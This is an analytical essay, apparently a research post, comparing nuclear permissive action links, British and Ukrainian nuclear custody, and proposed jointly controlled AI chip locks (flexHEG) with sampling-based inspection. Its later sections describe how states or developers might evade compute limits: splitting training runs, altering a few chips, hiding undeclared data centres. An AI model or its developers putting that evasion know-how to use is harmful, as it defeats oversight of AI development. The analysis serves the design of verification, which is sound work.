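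The zeros on the panel are weaker evidence than they look, because they could in principle have been a resting position that the crew had to replace with the real code. The 1978 manual gives a fixed setting for normal conditions that was a resting position of this kind. Blair's better evidence is that the earlier checklist has no step for replacing the zeros, and that SAC's declassified history for 1977 describes a programme to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. A new panel would then work only with a code that arrived in the launch order.

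If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, it had been there until then. The Air Force denied that the code was 00000000 but did not address whether it was kept in the launch centres. The evidence for the zeros rests partly on the memories of Blair and other former crew members, but the test does not depend on which digits were used. Before the change, a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside, so the lock did not bind the crew.

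There are two explanations for why the change came. Bellovin credits Blair, who had pressed the Air Force about the locks after leaving it in 1974 and who in 1977 co-wrote an article on the risk that terrorists might seize a launch centre. Blair himself later said the change came because SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would have to go on duty more often, so SAC proposed to let one member sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, and SAC needed a technical safeguard to make up for it. Both explanations could be true, but SAC's own history supports the second, since it describes the new equipment as a way to prevent an unauthorised launch while one crew member slept.

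So a defence secretary's wish was not enough, and the lock started to work when the organisation in charge of it had its own use for it. This complicates the simple version of the sceptic's argument, because the owning state was divided. McNamara wanted the lock and SAC did not. SAC was formally his subordinate, but it set the codes, so in practice it decided whom the lock would stop. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, writes that presidents and defence secretaries "often floundered in the dark" about such things. A regulator that ordered a lock on AI chips and left a company to manage the keys could, like McNamara, believe for years that the lock was working when nobody had switched it on.

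According to Bellovin, even the working lock was meant only to stop misbehaviour by the officers in the launch centres, and senior officers had access to the codes.

### Britain's weapons without locks

Britain faced the same choice and decided against PALs. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that British weapons needed them, because the government had to be certain of "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the Navy nor the Royal Air Force fitted the locks, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a copy of a BBC report from November 2007. In *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, the security technologist Schneier (2007) noted that until 1998 the air force had bombs that took a key like that of a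 bicycle lock and needed no code. He added that most of the security was procedural.

Britain's defence ministry argued that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" to a submarine because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) gives a stronger reason than the size of the crew. Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on the command system between 2008 and 2014, explains that the submarines have no PALs because of the policy of "last resort". Each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, to be read only if an attack has devastated Britain and probably killed the government. If the missiles needed a code from London, the letter would be useless in that situation. The submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch them.

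Procedures serve in place of a lock. Two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage. On board, two officers other than the captain check the order and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. Like the American two-person rule, this guards against one person acting alone, even the captain. By the standard of the test, it does not bind a whole crew that has agreed to launch.

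Britain's choice is consistent with the idea that a state installs locks where it wants them. American bombs in Europe sat among foreign forces, so the danger was that the wrong people would use them. A British submarine is alone at sea with a British crew, and the government was more afraid that nobody would be left to give the order. The United States made a similar distinction among its own weapons, and until 1997 its missile submarines kept some technical ability to launch without contact with the national command.

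The comparison also raises doubt about whether PALs "worked", because no unauthorised launch is known from either the country with locks or the one without. The public record does not show whether the locks prevented anything in the United States or whether training and obedience were enough there too.

### Why the lock does not limit the president

At the top of the American system the lock has no effect, and the reason is worth setting out exactly. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the steps:

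1. The president confers with advisers, or with nobody, and chooses a war plan.
2. The Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity against the code on the "biscuit" card.
3. The centre sends the launch order directly to the crews. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the plan, the starting time, the unlock code and a further code that proves the order is genuine.
4. The crews compare that further code with one in their safe, enter the unlock code and launch.

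Only the command centre and its alternates have the unlock code. Under the test, the president lacks the secret, but this makes no difference because the president can order its release without the defence secretary's confirmation. Blair estimated that the crews could launch as many as 400 Minuteman missiles within five minutes of the order.

The staff of the command centre have the codes, so the lock does not stop them either, and the country relies instead on their training, numbers and loyalty. A lock of this kind constrains the people between the command centre and the weapon, but not those who issue the code or those who can tell them to issue it.

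*The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2016) argues that the nuclear command system is meant to guarantee that the president, and only the president, can authorise nuclear war whenever necessary, so people who ask what checks there are on the president misunderstand its purpose. PALs contribute by preventing anyone else from starting a nuclear war.

The president's power to authorize nuclear use began as a restraint on the military. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release another bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". President Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The National Security Council formalized the rule in 1948. The usual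 justification today is speed, since a president might have only minutes to answer an attack. Both justifications assume that the danger lies with people below the president.

### Can a state bind its future self?

The best reply to the sceptic is that a state outlasts its leaders and can constrain them. It could pass a law against releasing a code, give part of the code to somebody the leader does not command, or establish habits that later leaders find hard to break. A president under such an arrangement would not have the code and could not order its release, so the lock would bind the most powerful person in the owning state without any foreign involvement.

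In the late 1940s the United States divided custody of its nuclear bombs. The military kept the non-nuclear parts and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores, so an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission did not have a complete one. This bound the generals but not the president, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president direct the commission to hand weapons over. Presidents could therefore end the arrangement without Congress changing the law. The division did not last, because new designs came with the core sealed inside and officials feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to assemble the bombs. Wellerstein writes that the military had 90% of the weapons by January 1961, when the Eisenhower administration ended.

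Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that no American statute lays down a procedure for using nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have tried to create one. A 1972 bill would have required Congress to authorise any first use in advance, and a 2017 bill would have required a declaration of war that expressly allowed first use. Knight-Boyle (2025) found that the president still needs nobody's approval to use nuclear weapons.

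Promises to allies have been no better at binding the United States. In 1943 it agreed with Britain that neither would use atomic weapons against a third party without the other's consent, and Gower notes that the bombings of Japan did require British approval. The Atomic Energy Act ended that agreement three years later. Britain spent years asking for a new commitment, and in 1952 it obtained a promise of joint decisions about the use of its bases "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1962 the NATO allies obtained a promise of consultation "if time permits". According to Knight-Boyle, successive presidents since Truman have refused to accept anything firmer.

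These escape clauses resemble Wiesner's provision for releasing the combination in the field. One of the better proposals for reform, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists, has a similar exception. The president would need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but could decide alone if they were out of reach. The exception is sensible, since without it an enemy could prevent a launch by killing one person. But it also makes the rule weakest in an emergency, when a leader is most likely to want to break it.

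States have also loosened their controls when they were afraid. Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president during a major attack, and Kennedy left those instructions in place even as he ordered the locks. Standing orders in force from 1957 provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed them in 1968, and the last known delegation of this kind ended in 1992. Better warning and communications had made it easier to withdraw authority. Controls have tightened for decades, but each step was a choice, and a government that feared losing its communications could choose differently.

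Some former commanders have said that officers would refuse an illegal order. Blair was unconvinced, partly because the order goes straight to the crews, so a senior officer who objected would almost certainly be too late to stop it. Military culture also trains people to obey. In 1973 the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering for asking how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The usual counterexample is James Schlesinger, the defence secretary who reportedly told the military in 1974 to check any unusual order from President Nixon with him or the secretary of state. Wellerstein doubts the story and thinks such an instruction would have been unconstitutional. Even if the story is true, the safeguard depended on one official's willingness to break the rules.

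The reply does better outside the United States. Wellerstein collects what is known of other countries, with due warning that much of it is uncertain:

- In France, the president reportedly has half of the necessary codes, and the senior military officer on the president's staff has the other half.
- In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a device for authorising a strike, and at least two of the three must agree.
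- In Israel, the prime minister and the defence minister may both have to consent. When one person holds both posts, another minister takes the second role.
- In China, the heads of two committees must start the process, but at the time Wellerstein wrote the same man headed both.

If these descriptions are right, some states use locks or procedures to restrain even the head of government, so the claim that an owning state can never restrain its own leader is too strong. A French president who wanted to launch in a rage would apparently need another person's half of the code. Finding a more compliant officer would take at least a little time, and a delay of hours might be enough to prevent a launch ordered on impulse or because of a false alarm.

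A second key gives less protection against a determined leader. The leader usually appoints, outranks or can dismiss the second key holder, and one man can come to hold both roles without any change to the rules, as happened in China. Israel apparently anticipated this and wrote a rule against it, but an Israeli government could presumably change the rule. With enough time, a united government can replace the officials, rewrite the procedure or refit the weapon. A second key would restrain that government for longer only if it could not appoint, dismiss or command the key holder, and could not build another lock.

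## The case for locks that rival states design and inspect together

A state can neither dismiss nor command a rival government that holds a key to its lock. On a third view of the precedent, a lock can therefore bind a state that has agreed to it, can inspect it, and benefits because the same lock binds its rivals. Each state would want to keep its own lock working so that the other side did the same.

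Arms control already relies on this kind of bargain. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Nobody could have ordered Russia to admit the inspectors. But the inspectors checked the missiles without locking them, so START is a better precedent for mutual inspection than for mutual locks.

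A shared lock could meet the first two conditions of the sceptic's test even when applied to a whole government. The government would have only one of several keys, and it could not order the other states to use theirs. Whether it could defeat or replace the lock in time depends on the hardware and on how soon the other states would notice.

### What a flexHEG device would do

The most detailed proposal of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), an idea of the researcher David Dalrymple. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that there be no workable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the device, and that the parties be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, then commissioned three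 longer papers, published in 2025.

The first of them, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes a secure enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and an auxiliary "guarantee processor". All data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world go through this processor, which compares what the chip is doing with the agreed rules and signs statements about the result. If sensors in the enclosure detect a break-in, a separate circuit erases the secret keys so that the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit can also blow many microscopic fuses, which ruins the chip. Whether such an enclosure could withstand attack by a state's laboratories is a separate question.

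Suppose the agreement limits how much computation may go into training one model. A large run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the same work can be counted twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back with a total of 3,000, chip A could add that total to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025) avoid this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by having each device keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed. Chip A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, and reports 3,000. They estimate that the list would take up about 30 megabytes for a million contributors, which is little compared with what the chips already exchange. The signed statement only needs to confirm that the total is under the limit, without giving the exact figure.

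A developer might try to evade the limit by splitting one large run into several and passing off each run's results as outside data for the next. To prevent this, the devices could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had checked where it came from, or had recorded its digital fingerprint some months earlier. With a three-month wait between stages, a developer who wanted ten times the permitted computation would need more than two years.

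The guarantee processor cannot detect a user's intent. A search for weaknesses in a computer system is the same computation whether the user means to repair or exploit them. An agreement could therefore limit the size of training runs much more easily than it could ban malicious use.

The parties could use the same device in two different ways. In a verification-based agreement, it only signs statements about what the chip has done. The owner can still run anything, but the other parties would notice a missing or incriminating statement. In a ruleset-based agreement, the device blocks any job that breaks the rules, so only this version is a lock in the way that a PAL is.

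### Who would sign the rules

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose giving the keys to a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The approvers sign the rules, not each training run, and all of them must sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a device without a current version locks down, which forces everyone to install the latest rules. A failed negotiation could therefore stop every chip, so a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules.

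Deciding how many signatures an extension should need is difficult. If it needed all of them, any one state could demand concessions from the others by threatening not to sign. A state that had secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips could even shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, but if there are only three approvers, two of them could act together against the third.

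Aarne and Petrie suggest partial remedies for secret extensions. Devices could report which version of the rules they are running. Each state could also keep its signing key inside a protected device that numbers every signature, which would make it hard to approve two conflicting versions.

States could instead vote on changes. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, blocking it would take four. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, a coalition could write rules that slow down the chips or models that one country mainly uses. Smaller states might share one approver's key. If every approver has a veto, the one least worried about a risk decides whether there is a rule against it.

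If an operating licence from any one of several major states were enough to keep a chip running, those states could shut down a chip only if they all refused to license it. This would protect a country from a single hostile licensor. But each major state could always license its own chips, so the licences would restrain companies and smaller countries but not the major states. To bind the major states, the agreement would need rules that none of them could change alone.

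If an approver withdrew, the unanimity rule would prevent the others from adopting new rules without its signature. They could not even remove it from the list of approvers, because that change would also need its signature. They could only extend the old rules. The departing state's existing chips would still be subject to those rules as long as the enclosures held, and it would need new chips to escape them. Aarne and Petrie note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that the parties could deliberately keep it that way. A state could leave a verification-based agreement much more quickly by no longer providing statements, and the others would presumably stop too.

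### How this differs from a PAL

| | PAL | Jointly controlled chip lock |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Secret | Open to inspection by every party |
| Key holder | The United States alone | Several states |
| Why the possessor accepts it | Orders, or the terms of an alliance | A treaty that binds its rivals too |
| Whom it must stop | Subordinates, allies, thieves and enemy troops | The state that has the chips |
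| How long it must hold | Until the owner can retake the weapon | As long as the chips are useful |

The United States can keep the workings of a PAL secret because no other government has to trust the device with its own weapons. A state asked to install a jointly controlled lock throughout its data centres would want to examine every part of it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and hidden flaws might be even harder to find in a physical enclosure. Secrecy would also give little protection, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the design anyway.

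States that distrust one another have several ways to build such a device. They could design it together and justify each choice to the other side's experts. They could also put two guarantee processors in every device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock down if the outputs differ. A flaw that one bloc hid in its processor would then be useless unless the other bloc's processor had the same flaw. Finally, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not swap the guarantee processors in this way, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

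The parties would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc be present, that chips go to randomly chosen testing sites, and that experts examine about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this last check alone would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. Each buyer would receive a random mix of devices, so nobody could collect a doctored batch.

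The biggest difference from a PAL is who has the device. American troops guard the bombs in Europe, but a jointly controlled lock would sit in a data centre run by the state it is meant to restrain, and that state might control the guards and engineers too. Its treaty partners could only send inspectors. PALs are therefore poor evidence for this proposal, which has to rely mainly on the record of arms control inspections.

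### Making tampering visible instead of impossible

The 2024 memo proposed that each chip check its own compliance, in the hope that this would make a chip register, location checks and human inspections unnecessary. The 2025 papers largely give up on avoiding inspections, at least for early versions. They argue that a new device would not merit that much trust until it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of the chips occasionally. The inspectors would therefore need to know who has the chips and where. The memo also expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

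If inspectors have to come anyway, the enclosure may not need to be unbreakable. Shavit's scheme assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that would break the rules only if it could still appear to be following them. Tamper evidence is enough to deter such a party, because a state that could defeat the locks on its own chips could not expect to do so unnoticed.

Ansari recommends this standard and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites and monitors them remotely. It works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down a facility from a distance. Its safeguards are meant to make diversion likely to be detected, and other governments then decide how to respond.

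Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for proving what a chip has done. A guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip if tampered with, because a state that no longer cares about being caught can break a seal. Tamper evidence therefore suits an agreement based on verification, but not rules meant to hold against open defiance. It would also be quicker to introduce. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals have apparently proved breakable, but they think it would be hard to break and replace the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

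Shavit describes a scheme in which each chip's firmware records, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. An inspector later picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical damage and reads the stored fingerprints. The developer must produce training records that account for each fingerprint, and both sides check these records using a method that keeps the data and model confidential. One chip can be enough to expose a training run that used thousands of chips. A state that did not want foreigners in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

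### What a random sample can find

Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and has secretly altered 100 of them. Inspectors choose 300 at random. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound is about

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip after examining only 3% of the total. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because they do not examine the same chip twice.)

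The chance that a random sample includes an altered chip depends much more on the share of chips altered than on the size of the stock. If 1% of a million chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including one. If only 100 of the million were altered, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling is therefore good at catching cheating that needs many chips, such as a large training run, but poor at catching a state that needs only a few. Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model from the protected system might require compromising just one device.

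The 95% figure also holds only if examining an altered chip always reveals the alteration. If it did so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered chips would fall to about 78%. A second random sample of the same size would bring the chance back to about 95%, if the state could not repair or remove the altered chips between samples. The inspectors must also choose chips at random, and the state must not learn their choice early enough to swap the chips.

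Shavit applies similar reasoning to the whole world. Suppose there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching any forbidden run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or take longer. But the calculation treats every country's chips as a single pool, which is the safest way to deal with a government that borrows a few chips from each of many companies. It also assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are.

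### Why the parties might agree and stay

All of this requires states that want an agreement, and no hardware can supply that wish. Supporters can reply that rivals may both prefer restraint but be unable to trust each other's promises, and that better verification would help with the trust. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when two rivals would keep such an agreement. Give the agreement a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of W, and both losing and catastrophe a value of 0. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first side to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if

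W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should break the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. Fast detection makes a state less likely to be that confident, because the other side can respond before the cheat builds a lead. Inspections could therefore help hold the agreement together even though they cannot stop a violation.

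The result depends heavily on the numbers. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, with the other values unchanged, the threshold is 61%. A state already well ahead would be harder to recruit. With an 80% chance of winning and the original values, it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. The weaker side could offer concessions, but the model gives no reason to expect an agreement between states that think the danger is small.

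A state could also sign and later leave, as states can leave other arms control treaties. Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, even though a ruleset's lock would keep working after a state changed its mind. Suppose one side secretly discovers a flaw that frees all its chips at once. Under a ruleset, the other side's chips would still be locked when it learned of the breach, and the cheating side could refuse to sign any change that would release them. Under a verification-based agreement, the other side could respond at once with all its chips. However, such an agreement could collapse very suddenly, because both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready for a race.

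### Chips outside the agreement

Inspectors cannot sample a chip they do not know about. If the 100 altered chips in the example were in a secret building, examining all 10,000 declared chips would not reveal them. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with undeclared material, but Ansari notes that chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

Aarne and Petrie propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. So few factories can make advanced chips that inspectors could plausibly count what leaves them. Under the proposal, chips, data centres, factories and some chip-making machines would all be registered and subject to random inspections. There would also be a census of existing chips that lack a guarantee processor, and some of these would be recalled to add one. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt, since a state that bought enough of them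 to matter would attract attention.

A government could still report that some chips had been lost or stolen and move them to a hidden site. If chips do sometimes go missing, nobody could be sure that it was lying. Licences would help, because the parties could refuse to renew those of the missing chips, but only if the licences were designed so that the government could not renew them itself. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres, as they have looked for undeclared nuclear sites. Each state would depend partly on its own spies, and a state without a capable intelligence service would have to rely on what others chose to tell it.

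## Does a lock hold against a government that has the weapon but not the code?

Ukraine in the 1990s is the closest nuclear parallel to a state that hosts locked hardware. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, while the codes stayed in Moscow. Ukraine had warheads on its territory for another four and a half years, until the last ones left for Russia in June 1996.

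Ukraine clearly met two of the three conditions for a lock to bind it, since it did not have the codes and could not order anyone in Moscow to release them. The third is less certain, because Ukraine might have been able to defeat the locks in the time it had. Wiesner had not trusted the American locks of 1962 to hold in a foreign power's hands, and Ukraine had its own missile factories.

### What Ukraine had and who controlled it

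Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, a study based on Ukrainian and American archives, count 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos. The 130 SS-19s carried six warheads each and the 46 SS-24s carried ten each, for a total of 1,240. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers, whose nuclear weapons lay in depots about a mile from the runways. Counts of the bombers' weapons, mostly cruise missiles, range from about 500 to 1,068. Another 2,000 to 3,000 tactical weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range bombs, had all gone to Russia by May 1992.

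Outsiders took some time to work out who had custody of the warheads. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the disarmament talks, recalls in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) that the State Department at first believed Russia still ran the warhead stores. In autumn 1993 Ukrainian officials told the Americans that only Ukrainian personnel ran them, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer. Mariana Budjeryn, whose history of the episode had described three central stores as under Moscow's control, accepts the correction. She cites the memoir of a former missile commander, who wrote that those stores passed to Ukraine in 1992.

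*An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995) records a similar admission from September 1993. Yevgeny Maslin, the Russian general responsible for nuclear munitions, said that Russia had lost "de facto" control of the weapons in Ukraine. He said Ukraine had "full control" of them but could not launch them. Only Russia's president had the briefcase and the code that could authorise a launch.

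Ukraine also claimed to own the weapons. Its foreign ministry argued in December 1992 that Ukraine was an equal successor to the Soviet Union, and in July 1993 its parliament voted 226 to 15 for a defence doctrine that treated the strategic weapons as Ukrainian property. Russia replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised only nuclear and non-nuclear states, not temporary owners. American officials avoided the argument, but accepted that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads.

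Ukraine was the host, possessor and would-be owner of the weapons, while Russia was the key holder. The maker's role was split, because a Ukrainian factory had built the SS-24s. Ukraine's case resembles that of an exported AI chip much more than an American bomb in Belgium does.

### A shared command with one set of codes

On 8 December 1991 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union at an end and set up the Commonwealth of Independent States. They agreed to keep a single command over the nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, which also had some, joined them later that month. On paper, the four countries' leaders were to decide jointly on any use of nuclear weapons, over a special telephone line to Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces. But Shaposhnikov and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, held the authority to launch.

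The other leaders' say may have shrunk within days. Under the 21 December agreement, as Skootsky summarises it, all four leaders should agree before any use, but under the 30 December agreement Russia would decide after consulting the other three.

Yeltsin then allegedly issued a secret decree that let the Russian president order a strike in an emergency without consulting anybody. Sinovets and Budjeryn trace the allegation to the minutes of a meeting on 25 January 1992, in which Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, mentioned the decree to the French foreign minister. One remark in a diplomatic meeting is thin evidence, although Nazarbayev had good reason to find out about the decree because he was one of the leaders it would have bypassed.

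The arrangement was weak even if the story is false. Yeltsin could have bypassed the other republics without new equipment or their help, because he had the codes and a telephone was all they had. They also had no way to check whether such a decree existed. Yeltsin once explained, "They don't know how things work" (quoted from Budjeryn's book in Shaw 2023, *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament*).

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a technical veto on launches because he feared that Russia might fire missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told Ukraine's defence council that it could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. By September Kravchuk had a spoken code instead, which he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The general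 was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it.

This gave Kravchuk a veto only as long as the general was loyal to him. Ukrainian officials seemed confident that it would work, according to Pifer, but no crisis ever tested it. The host's "key" in NATO's arrangement was also never tested in a crisis.

Shaposhnikov was uncomfortable with the joint command for a different reason. When Russia demanded control of all the weapons in January 1993, he said, "At present they are controlled by me and I am not a state." Ukraine's former chief of staff recalls that, as late as 1994, a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine under Russian operational control and let Ukraine block a launch. Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped the idea. It had already argued that running the forces jointly would require a close alliance with Russia, which Ukraine wanted to avoid.

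If one party holds all the codes, multiparty control amounts to that party's promise to consult the others. Cryptographers already knew how to split a code among several leaders, but Russia would have had to rebuild its command system to do this and had little reason to. A chip agreement among several governments would need to give each of them a working key from the start.

### How long might the locks have held?

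Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain operational control, the ability to launch without Russia, range from a few months to a year and a half, though they do not all measure the same thing. One of the earliest appeared in TIME magazine. Another is in Blair's *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993). A third is in *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, in which the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press describes archival research by George Bogden of Columbia Law School.

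| Estimate | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months to a year | Senior Russian officers, December 1992 (TIME) | Codes for 1,650 warheads, especially those on cruise missiles and bombs |
| 8 months to a year | Russian defence ministry experts, May 1993 (Skootsky) | Aiming the long-range missiles at new targets |
| "Within months" | An unnamed American intelligence analyst, June 1993 (Skootsky) | Launching the long-range missiles |
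| "Several months" | Blair, summer 1993 | Long-range missiles with new targets, if Russia did not interfere |
| 6 to 18 months | Two works from 1993, by DeWing and Kincade (Sinovets and Budjeryn) | Launch control |
| 12 to 18 months | Unnamed "Western analysts" (Euromaidan Press) | Complete control of the arsenal |

The last estimate may not be independent of the one above it. It matches the upper part of that range, but Euromaidan Press does not name the analysts.

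Blair returned to the subject in a 1995 book chapter. The passages that Sinovets and Budjeryn quote from it discuss cost and the quality of the locks but give no estimate in months, although people often cite the chapter as a further estimate. Blair thought the initial direct cost of "cobbling together" a Ukrainian deterrent would be "relatively small". He dismissed the cruise missiles' PALs as "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

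Another reason to treat the figures as rough guesses is that the Russian officers' figure, which was mainly about the bombers' weapons, is no shorter than the figures for the long-range missiles. One would expect it to be much shorter, because according to Blair the bombers' weapons had the weakest safeguards of any Soviet strategic system.

Some of the people giving estimates also had an interest in the answer. Alarming estimates helped Russia, which wanted Western governments to press Ukraine to disarm. Both the Russian military and the CIA reported Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn find these reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from deliberate attempts to cause alarm. In August 1993 a newspaper interview quoted a Ukrainian deputy defence minister as saying that Ukraine had almost broken the launch codes, but two days later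 his ministry denied that he had said it.

If Ukraine had started work in December 1991 and needed 18 months, the longest estimate, it could have launched the weapons by June 1993. That was seven months before it agreed on terms for giving them up and three years before the last warhead left, so on these figures the locks alone would not have held long enough.

But the calculation assumes that Ukraine could work undisturbed. Blair's "several months" applied only if Ukraine had "the freedom to operate with impunity", and he expected that Russia might resist with military force. None of the estimates covers how long the work would take under that threat, and a Russian attack might have ended the work.

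### Why Ukraine did not try

Ukraine probably had the necessary skills. Its Pivdenmash factory had been the Soviet Union's largest producer of intercontinental missiles, and another Ukrainian firm, Monolit, had made devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles. The head of Khartron said in July 1993 that Ukraine could develop its own means of launching the missiles. Kravchuk agreed in October that the country had the scientific and technical potential, but said "we have not set ourselves this task."

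The missiles Ukraine knew best were the least useful to it. The SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The SS-19s could fly shorter distances, but their fuel was highly toxic and their service life was due to end in 1998. The bombers' cruise missiles suited Ukraine's needs better and had weaker locks. Using them might have required more than a code, since Blair reported that Russia had earlier removed some of their guidance components. Even so, if the locks had been the main obstacle, Ukrainian supporters of a deterrent would probably have concentrated on these weapons. But Shaw notes Budjeryn's finding that the cruise missiles "did not have a lobby".

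Upkeep was a more serious problem. Ukraine relied on Russia to service the warheads and some of the missiles, and Kravchuk worried that his country could become "a hostage of its own missiles". In November 1993 eleven leading Russian weapons designers warned that poor storage of warheads in Ukraine could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The designers may have been exaggerating, but Ukraine had few experts who could say so with confidence. Ukraine had some leverage in return, because Russia depended on Ukraine's Pivdenmash plant to service its SS-18 missiles.

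The warheads would also have expired within five to ten years, and Ukraine could not make new ones. It mined uranium but had no plant to enrich it, no plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and no warhead factory. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) cites a 1993 Ukrainian study which estimated that enrichment would take five to seven years to establish. If work had begun at once, enriched uranium would have become available between 1998 and 2000, just as the old warheads began to expire, so Ukraine might have been able to replace them with little time to spare.

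Ukraine's space agency estimated that enrichment, a warhead factory and a new control system for the SS-24s would cost about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing the material from expired warheads to cost a further $400 million to $500 million a year. Ukraine's economy was collapsing at the time, and unlocking the weapons would have cost much less than keeping them.

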